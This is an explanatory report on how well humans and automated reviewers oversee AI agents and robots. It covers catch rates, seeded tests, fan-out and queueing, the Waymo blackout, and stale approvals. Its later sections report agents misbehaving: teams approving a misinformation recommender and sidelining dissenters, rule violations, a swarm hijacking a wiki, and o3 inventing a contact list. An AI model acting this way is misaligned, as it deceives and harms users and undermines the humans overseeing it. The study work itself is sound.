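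Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the second group which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men, so human oversight didn't cancel the AI's bias. But even when the AI clearly rated one applicant higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were too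 reluctant to rely on the AI, and partly overruled it to suit their own preferences.

Discrimination is also harder to catch than a dangerous command. Choosing one man over one woman may be reasonable, and the bias shows only across many choices. A reviewer who looks at a month's decisions together can notice it more easily than one who approves each decision separately.

Older research suggests that giving people the final say often makes decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in making decisions, and combinations showed more promise in creating content. MIT Sloan reports that combinations worked better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Where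 the AI was better, people tended to make its results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and human involvement lowered its accuracy.

These experiments used AI systems that are now very old. If the pattern still holds, giving a human the final say will do harm on more tasks as AI improves. But the finding applies less directly to a reviewer who can only stop actions, because she can delay useful work but can't reverse a correct block.

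People add more to automated review when their mistakes differ from the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining several independent diagnoses from both people and AI models was more accurate than using either alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, mostly missed the same commands as the machine.

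### Does reviewing wear away skill?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more a machine does, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to take over, leaving the operator least prepared when it matters most. Hawley's account of bored Patriot crews is an example. The testers' decline over a single session was probably a loss of attention, which rest might restore, but Bainbridge was also concerned about the loss of skill, which takes practice to recover.

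The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the software arrived, the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

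Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. According to Scientific American, the researchers' explanation is that doctors who are used to such help may become less motivated and focused without it.

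Another possible explanation is that the doctors were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference well within chance variation. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, but showed no significant lasting improvement. The study was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. Its doctors also used the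 software throughout one period and then stopped, whereas the Polish doctors switched back and forth.

Losing skill by relying on AI is therefore a plausible risk, but the medical evidence for it is limited and mixed. That evidence also comes from doctors who already had years of practice. Someone who has an agent write code in a language she never learned has no skill in that language to lose, and practising her old work would not teach her to notice the agent's mistakes.

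### Testing reviewers with planted dangers

A seeded test measures a reviewer's catch rate by planting dangers that the tester already knows about. Airport security does this when software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. Anthropic's altered prompts and Apollo's artificial attacks were seeded tests too. A company could test its own engineers in much the same way:

1. A tester writes imitations of dangerous commands, including ambiguous ones, based on real incidents where possible.
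2. The software shows them at random times among ordinary requests and makes sure that none of them can run, whatever the engineer decides.
3. It records her decision, how long she took and how many requests she had already seen that day.
4. It tells her afterwards that the command was a test, so that she doesn't waste time investigating it.
5. The tester also checks how many safe commands she rejected.

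The last step is necessary because somebody who rejects 30 per cent of dangerous commands and 30 per cent of safe ones is only guessing. The number of planted commands also matters. If c is the catch rate and n is the number planted, the margin of error is roughly

2 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

For a reviewer who catches about half of the dangerous commands planted to test her, a test with 25 commands has a margin of error of 20 percentage points, and a test with 100 has a margin of 10. At two a day, planting 100 commands would take 50 working days. The tester could plant them more often, but a reviewer who sees a dangerous command every few minutes will probably be more alert than one who sees a real one every few months. The test would then overstate her usual catch rate.

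A seeded test can also help estimate how many real dangerous commands get past the reviewer. Suppose an engineer catches 14 per cent of planted commands and stops 14 real dangerous ones over the same period. The agent probably proposed about 100 real dangerous commands, and about 86 of them ran. This estimate works only if the planted commands are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

Automated reviewers are easier to test than people because they can judge thousands of planted commands without getting tired. But good test commands are hard to write. If the same AI model writes the tests and does the reviewing, it may leave out the dangers it doesn't recognise. Real incidents and outside attackers like Apollo help supply the missing cases.

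### What would settle the question

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed using human overseers only where tests had proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and co-authors, 2025) develops a statistical method for comparing the decisions of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for people who oversee agents in their own work.

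A convincing trial would randomly assign real working sessions to one of four kinds of review: an engineer approves every high-impact action, an automated reviewer decides alone, either of them can block an action, or the engineer sees only what the automated reviewer escalates. An independent team would plant the same mix of clear and ambiguous dangers in each, and count catches, false alarms and the time people spent. The engineers would work on their own projects, where a mistake would matter to them.

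The trial would also need to measure how often people catch dangerous commands that the automated reviewer misses. The team could run its planted commands through the reviewer first, then show engineers the ones it missed, mixed in with ordinary requests. About 140 missed commands would be enough to measure a catch rate near 10 per cent to within five percentage points. If the reviewer misses 11 per cent, the team would need to write about 1,300 commands to get 140 misses.

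If engineers caught half of those 140 commands, a company would have a strong reason to keep them approving high-impact actions, even alongside a good automated reviewer. If they caught about 5 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would do better to have them spend most of their time setting limits and auditing samples, and to keep human approval for the few actions where even a small improvement justifies the effort.

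## How many systems one person can oversee

Anthropic's testers each worked with a single coding agent and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Many companies want one person to oversee dozens of agents or vehicles. Robotics researchers have studied this problem for more than twenty years, and they use the term "fan-out" for the number of systems one person can supervise at once without performance falling.

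### The basic formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time (NT) as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Their simplest robot drives in the direction its operator chose until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to understand the problem and give a new instruction.

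Each robot therefore needs her for IT minutes out of every NT + IT. Dividing the whole cycle by her share of it gives the number of robots she can keep going:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 27 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes an engineer three minutes. Each agent takes three minutes of her time in every thirty, so she can oversee ten.

Letting each agent work alone for longer doesn't necessarily let the engineer oversee more of them. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the time an agent can work alone is linked to the time its operator must spend on it. A robot that took its instructions in formal logic might run for hours, but writing them could take so long that the operator gained nothing. Similarly, an agent that works alone for 117 minutes produces more code to check. If checking it takes 13 minutes, the engineer can still oversee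 only ten agents.

Interaction time is hard to observe because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate it from the average number of robots a person keeps active when given more than she can handle. If she keeps ten robots active and each stays active for thirty minutes per instruction, she must be spending about three minutes on each instruction.

### Waiting and switching

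The basic formula gives too high a number, because it leaves out the time a system spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A system may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If the engineer's agents wait three minutes on average, her fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. If she also needs a minute to remember what each agent was doing, it falls to about 4.9. Cummings and Mitchell treat this switching time as part of the interaction time, but they had no way to measure it separately. Waiting times also grow as she takes on more agents, so a company can't assume that times measured with three agents will be the same with ten.

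In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission and changed the drones' plans when targets or threats changed. Problems the person hadn't noticed accounted for 63 per cent of the time drones spent waiting for attention in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help the software gave.

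The 36 per cent cut came with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. People using it focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But if unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting, a company would gain more from better alerts than from faster reviews.

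The number of systems a person can oversee also depends on how much they trust them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long a robot can really work alone and how long the person thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people manage, and do so by more when the person's estimate is less accurate. For instance, an engineer who checks her agents every 9 minutes, when they could safely run for 27, can oversee only four. If she leaves them for an hour, each may spend 33 minutes stuck or doing damage.

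### One commander and more than a hundred robots

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled between one and twelve aircraft. The US military research agency DARPA later tried far larger numbers in its OFFSET programme, which ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe how one commander at a time directed up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles through a mock town. They conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

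The commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries automatically swapped places with charged drones. According to Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

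Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Workload exceeded the overload threshold in 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17. Sensors failed at times, and the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled some gaps with values from a model.

The exercise shows that one person can direct a very large group, but it is much weaker evidence that she can oversee each member. If 180 robots work in six groups, she has six plans to follow, and a low workload doesn't show that she would notice one robot about to do something dangerous. A swarm can also complete its mission after losing several robots, whereas a robotaxi company can't accept the deaths of several passengers. The exercise had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system since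 2017, and other staff in the field changed batteries and watched for safety problems.

Newer systems go further in turning many instructions into one. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A language model writes code to plan the flights, a separate agent for each drone checks possible incidents, and the operator receives the locations with supporting photographs. The paper tests the system with one to five drones and derives a rule for predicting how long a mission will take. Typing one request greatly reduces the time the operator spends giving instructions. The number of drones she can oversee may rise less, because she still has to judge the photographs and won't receive one of a fire that every agent missed.

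Watching individual drones remains difficult. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and viewers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more at once lowered it. After a small decrease, people reported a workload at least as high as when they had already been watching the smaller number. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring and that no single swarm size suits every task. Even so, the results suggest that a supervisor covering for an absent colleague should take over the extra systems a few at a time.

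### Why delays rise so steeply

A person may be able to handle the total amount of work and still answer too late. The delay depends on her load:

load = (requests per hour × minutes per request) / (60 × number of reviewers)

If the load is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate. Requests wait even when it is below 1, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. With one reviewer, requests at random times and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is

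w = r × load / (1 − load)

Here r is the average review time. If reviews take an engineer five minutes on average, she waits for work about as often as it waits for her at six requests an hour, but not at eleven:

| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes |

Going from 9 to 11.4 requests an hour adds about a quarter to her work but makes the average wait more than six times as long. If each decision must be made within thirty minutes, about one answer in five comes too late at 9 requests an hour, and about three in four at 11.4. The model also assumes that she works equally well however busy she is, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

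A large team with a shared queue has much shorter waits at the same load, because each request goes to whoever becomes free first. This is one reason a robotaxi company can manage with few helpers.

### Waymo's 70 helpers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Helpers only answer questions the cars send, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of how busy they are.

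Suppose each car sends one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. A car then runs for 59 minutes between answers, and the basic formula gives each helper a fan-out of 60 cars. On average, 50 of the team's 70 helpers are busy, a load of 71 per cent. If the questions arrive independently, fewer than one in a hundred has to wait.

If each car sends two questions an hour instead, Waymo needs 100 helpers. The 70 it has can answer 4,200 of the 6,000 questions that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After one hour, a car with a new question waits about 26 minutes. Even if the rate then returns to normal, the helpers need another hour and a half to clear the backlog.

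These request rates are assumptions, because Waymo and its competitors refused to disclose the real ones. Some of Waymo's 70 also do other work, such as dealing with emergency services after a collision, which leaves fewer people to answer questions. But some of the 3,000 cars are probably parked or charging at any given time.

Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on the average time helpers spend per ride. Seventy people working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average is at most about 1.8 minutes. That limit is consistent with a wide range of request rates, and it doesn't show what happens in the worst hour of the year.

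### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

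Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People who could have reported the blockages also had to wait; KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* describes a 911 dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency-services hotline.

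The assumed figures show why a team large enough for an ordinary day can fail like this. If 3,000 cars each send one question an hour, independently of one another, the helpers receive about 50 a minute, usually give or take seven, and rarely more than 70. That calculation no longer holds when one event prompts many cars to send the same question.

Suppose 1,000 cars meet dark signals at the same moment and each needs a one-minute answer. All 70 helpers would need about 14 minutes to answer them, even if no other cars needed help. By then, the first cars might have reached another dark signal and need help again. The same 1,000 questions would occupy less than one extra helper if they were spread over a day, so they barely change the average number of cars per helper. A company that plans its staffing from that average will miss the problem.

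In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the outage, law professor Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue of questions from cars may have made the delays worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If helpers answer questions in the order they arrive, they may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Somebody has to work out which car should move first, which is hard for a system that treats every car as independent.

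AI agents can produce the same kind of surge. If a company's login service fails, 200 agents may all report within a minute that they can't reach a database and ask permission to try another route. An engineer who normally receives nine requests an hour would need more than sixteen hours to review all 200 at five minutes each. One of the ways groups of agents can fail, according to Reid and colleagues, is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

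### Limiting each reviewer's load

One remedy is to limit each person's workload. American rules for small civilian drones already do this: anyone who flies a drone, commands its flight or watches it as an observer may handle only one aircraft at a time, unless they have a waiver (*GURU*, 2026). The rule is easy to enforce, but the limit is the same whether a drone needs constant steering or can fly a whole route by itself.

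A limit on the reviewer's workload adapts better than a limit on the number of systems. If a company keeps its engineer busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, and each review takes five minutes, she can receive at most 8.4 requests an hour. At that rate, the average wait is about 12 minutes. When requests exceed the limit, the company can stop new agents from starting, send the excess to another reviewer, or narrow what the agents may do, as Blycha and colleagues propose.

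Companies have to accept either idle staff or idle machines. At one question per car per hour, Waymo would need 72 helpers to stay at or below 70 per cent. At two questions it would need 143, half of whom would have little to do on a normal day. A company could instead train other employees to help in emergencies, but they would take time to arrive and be out of practice. Taking vehicles off the road is cheaper if the company acts before the queue builds up. Cars already waiting at a junction still need answers after the company stops accepting passengers.

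### Answering many requests at once

When many requests have the same cause, one person can answer them together. After the outage, Waymo said it was updating all its cars to receive information about power failures and to cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. One helper can then confirm that a district has lost power, so that hundreds of others don't have to confirm it car by car.

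When many cars share one answer, a mistake in it reaches all of them. If helpers answer 1,000 cars' questions separately and get 1 per cent wrong, about ten cars get bad advice. With one shared answer, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of cars getting bad advice is ten either way, but a company can probably recover more easily from ten mistakes than from a thousand at once.

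But the shared answer saves enough time for the company to check it properly. If two people must both approve it and each independently makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a bad answer falls to one in 10,000. For their mistakes to be independent, the second person needs separate evidence, such as a call to the electricity company.

Overseers can also easily group questions that only look identical. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, so "treat this as a four-way stop" would have been wrong there even though the lights were dark. A shared answer should therefore cover a limited area, expire after a set time, and let each car respond to what it detects. The company can try it on a few cars before sending it to the rest. An engineer might safely tell all 200 agents that lost their database to wait ten minutes, but could not safely tell them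 all to use an administrator's password.

### When nobody answers in time

Neither remedy guarantees an answer, so each system still needs a safe fallback state. Smith argues that pausing in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, shouldn't count as a safe state. He has proposed that the engineering standard for automated vehicles specify the minimum a car must achieve when it stops driving.

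Pulling over is better for one car, but a fallback can fail when too many systems use it at once. Hundreds of cars may need the same few parking spaces, and each one that can't find a space adds to the traffic. Cars also use power while they wait. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July. Some ran out of charge and needed towing.

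Emergency workers need a way to move such cars without waiting for the company. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that the manual overrides meant for these workers had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He asked California to require a working override and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. However, a thief or vandal could misuse the override if the company made it too easy to operate.

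Pausing a software agent is usually less harmful than stopping a vehicle, which can block an ambulance. But an agent that pauses partway through a change may leave a table locked, which may stop other agents that need it. Designers can reduce the damage by having the agent finish or undo its current step before it waits. They also need to calculate how long it can wait, because a fallback that is safe for ten minutes won't help much if the queue is two hours long.

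### Measuring a real limit

Robotaxi companies probably already have most of the missing data in their records. To check whether staffing is adequate, a regulator would need the number of requests per car per hour, their causes, the time each answer took, and the number of helpers free at that moment. The records should cover every minute of the busiest days, since an annual average would hide an outage lasting a few hours. They should also show which answers were wrong and where cars stopped while they waited. Regulators could then simulate a blackout in which thousands of cars send requests at once, and measure how long the last car waits for an answer.

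Researchers also need an experiment to study the oversight of AI agents, because they cannot learn from any company's logs which dangerous actions everyone missed. They could randomly assign engineers to oversee 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents doing real work, and plant dangers for the engineers to catch. They would measure catch rates, false alarms and waiting times over several weeks, including some days when many agents fail for the same reason. If engineers caught 60 per cent of the planted dangers with ten agents and 30 per cent with twenty, a company that needed at least 50 per cent would have to set its limit below twenty, even if the engineers said they felt comfortable overseeing that many.

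## Whether approving decisions one at a time prevents failures between systems

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Each carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and gives the crew instructions for avoiding them. The two devices exchanged signals to coordinate their instructions, which were for the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb. But a controller in Zurich had just told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew followed his instruction while the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided near Überlingen. All 69 people on the airliner and both pilots of the cargo plane died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

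The controller's instruction would have separated the two aircraft by a thousand feet if the 757 had stayed level. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev crew never told him what their TCAS had instructed, and that the 757's crew reported their descent only seconds before the collision. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The rules didn't settle which instruction to follow. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that a guide for pilots called TCAS a back-up to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first.

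German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its rules so that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over a controller's. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators wrote that a crew's only correct response to a TCAS instruction is to follow it, even if that means departing from a controller's orders.

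Aviation rules therefore require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system when it conflicts with the air traffic controller. Its "climb" and "descend" instructions to two aircraft are safe only as a pair, so a person who changes one of them can cause a collision. Controllers give orders rather than approve proposals, but a reviewer who sees one agent's request at a time also can't see whether it conflicts with another agent's actions.

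### How approval delays make systems overshoot

Systems can also fail together when nobody contradicts anyone. Suppose an agent keeps a website supplied with servers. Every minute it measures how many servers the site lacks and proposes to add 20 per cent of that number, or to remove 20 per cent of any surplus. An engineer approves each proposal, which takes effect after a delay. If x(t) is the shortage in minute t, k is the share of it that the agent corrects, and d is the delay in minutes, then

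x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The shortage settles at zero only if

0 < k < 2cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The ecologists Simon Levin and Robert May published this limit in 1976. When approval takes five minutes, the limit is about 0.285, so one agent with a k of 0.2 is stable. If a surge in traffic leaves the site 100 servers short, the agent overshoots because its approved proposals are based on old measurements. The shortage becomes a surplus of 60, then a shortage of about 34, and the swings gradually die out.

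Suppose another team runs an identical agent for the same site. Together the two agents correct 40 per cent of the shortage each minute, which is above the limit. The same surge leads to a surplus of 172 servers, then a shortage of 270, and the swings keep growing. Yet each engineer sees a measured shortage and a proposal to fix a fifth of it, which looks sound.

| Approval delay | Limit on the total correction | Agents that can safely correct 20% each |
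|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 4 |
| 3 minutes | 0.445 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 0.285 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.149 | 0 |

In this example the approval gate causes the failure, since the two agents would be stable without it. But the model is very simple, assuming a constant delay and agents that ignore requests already awaiting approval. If each agent subtracted the servers either had already requested, they would stop correcting the same shortage twice. The approval software could give them that information, because it holds both queues.

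Reid and colleagues, in their framework for groups of agents, recommend compulsory delays in some markets, apparently for the opposite reason. In their example, many shoppers' agents switch at once to the cheapest insurer, its price rises, and they all switch to the next one. A delay between decision and purchase would slow this cycle and give people time to respond. But if the agents still buy based on old prices, the delay may make the swings larger. CME's five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash avoided this problem because traders could change their orders before trading resumed. A delay is therefore safer if agents have to check prices again before they act.

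### Approvals that go stale

An action that was acceptable when approved can become unacceptable before it is carried out. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. They rechecked actions eight steps after a checking program had correctly approved them. Between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent were no longer acceptable, depending on the system. In a system that acts four times a second, eight steps take two seconds, so even an automated reviewer can be too slow.

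Their remedy is to give each approval an expiry date:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / recent change per step

Suppose a network may lose at most 10 per cent of its data packets. If it is losing 7 per cent, and that figure has lately moved by about half a point per step, an approval lasts six steps, after which the software uses a safe fallback. Expiring approvals this way reduced the share of stale approvals to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. A sudden jump in losses can still exceed the limit before an approval expires, and software that blocks more actions will let fewer stale ones through. In the sensor network, however, the system performed as well with the check as without it.

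Faster approval would not always help. In two of the five systems, the verdict on almost half of all proposed actions had changed after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. For such systems, the software has to repeat the check at the moment of action.

When agents share data, one agent's action can invalidate the approval given to another. Suppose one agent asks to delete an old copy of a database because a newer one exists, while another asks to delete the newer copy because the old one exists. Two engineers approve the requests, each after confirming that the other copy is there. Either deletion alone is safe, but together they destroy the data. Checking again for the other copy just before each deletion prevents this, as long as the two checks can't run at the same instant.

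The fresh check should cover only the facts that affect whether the action is safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored dataset that an agent may release because it has passed validation. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. If the software asked for approval again after every change, it would add many unnecessary requests to a queue that may already be too long.

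### Agents that block one another

Suppose a billing agent has locked the payments table and needs the customers table, while a support agent has locked the customers table and needs the payments table. Neither can continue, a situation called a deadlock. Many databases break deadlocks by cancelling one of the jobs. Requiring approval for each decision makes deadlocks more likely, because a lock that would have lasted two seconds may last ten minutes while the agent waits for approval.

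People can be part of the deadlock too. The billing agent's reviewer may want to see the corrected customer record before she approves a refund, while the support agent's reviewer wants to see the refund before he approves the correction. The database can't detect this deadlock because part of it is two people waiting for each other.

Agents can release their locks before they ask for approval, but other agents may then change the data, leaving the approval out of date. Or every agent can lock tables in the same fixed order, which prevents agents from waiting on each other in a circle. That works within one company, but separate companies would have to agree on the order. Each request also needs a time limit, after which the agent releases any locks it holds.

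Scheduling creates a similar problem. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a test in which up to seven students' agents each try to book half an hour with the same professor. A single agent that could see every calendar could schedule the meetings, but separate agents have to agree on one of several workable timetables, which is hard even when they are all honest and competent. If each agent also reserved a slot while it waited for its student's approval, the professor's calendar could fill with meetings that nobody had confirmed.

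### Four agents and a shared battery

Experiments in 2026 tested what happens when agents that behave acceptably alone work in groups. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated four electricity users, each represented by an AI agent, who shared an energy reserve. Each user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the daytime. An agent could cover the remaining 2.75 kWh from the reserve or switch off some of its user's equipment.

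The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own user's power on. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to conserve the reserve, and the agents couldn't communicate. The reserve could hold 60 kWh, started half full, and refilled fastest at that level. The researchers varied the refill rate and ran the simulation 180 times with small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, using four copies of one model each time.

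The agents kept the reserve healthy when it could replace at least the 11 kWh that the four users lacked each night, but drained it when it could replace at most 9.17 kWh. Over 24 rounds, the reserve averaged 39 to 58 per cent below its best level, depending on the model, and the users ended up with a less reliable supply. The researchers calculated that a shared policy of moderate use would have sustained the reserve.

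In the first half of these runs, the agents together requested about 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, or 2.8 kWh each per night when about 2.3 would have been sustainable. Nobody reviewed the requests in this experiment, but a reviewer who saw one agent ask for 2.8 kWh from a reserve of 30 would have had little reason to refuse. To see the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know the total requested and how fast the reserve refilled.

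The agents were small models with no way to agree on a fair share, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often better-equipped agents would fail. It is more useful as an example of a harm that cannot be seen in any single request.

### When agents approve one another's work

Agents did review one another in an experiment by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of harming the public. One of these jobs asked for ways to raise a regional bank's profits, and was based on a lender that had raised its own through discrimination. The other two tasks were software projects.

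Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written a proposal gave teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more jobs, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

The teams' records suggest two reasons. Managers divided each job into narrow tasks, and an agent that only had to prepare a financial forecast tended not to ask whether the plan was fair. The other agents ignored those that did raise concerns and later left them off emails.

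In the software teams, each programming agent had to get its work approved by another. In one run, an agent wrote a news recommender that gained views by promoting misinformation. The agent that reviewed it had written a more balanced version but approved the plan anyway. Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and didn't check whether the new work conflicted with their own.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, almost eliminated the ethics gap on the consulting jobs and a hospital task, but left it unchanged on the news task. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Better individual agents can therefore make better teams, but a company can't rely on that. The reviewers were AI agents from the same team, so a human reviewer with a wider view of the project might have objected.

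*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) examined a different weakness. It gave 200 tasks to 17 agents in seven departments, and 160 of the tasks led towards breaking a rule. Each agent knew only its own department's rules. GPT-5.4-mini did worst of the eight models, with a violation rate of 98 per cent, while the strongest had low rates overall. But when harmless pieces of information combined to reveal something sensitive, violation rates ranged from 15 to 85 per cent. A reviewer who knows only one department's rules would also have difficulty spotting such violations.

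Even a single agent can pass every check and still break a rule. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that nine AI models approved almost every step of two runs when given the steps separately, but flagged a leak when they compared the runs.

These are all simulations. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited. By October, *Worse Together* (2026) could cite serious incidents, including one in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. Nobody yet knows how common these failures are.

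### What a reviewer can see of a group

Reid and colleagues describe a small failure from a public experiment called the AI Village, where agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

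No sensible approval rule would have stopped an agent from creating an empty file. A reviewer would have had to trace the file back to o3's original claim to understand the mistake. Reid and colleagues argue that such tracing becomes very hard in larger groups, because the reasoning behind a decision is spread over many agents and handoffs, and no single log contains all of it.

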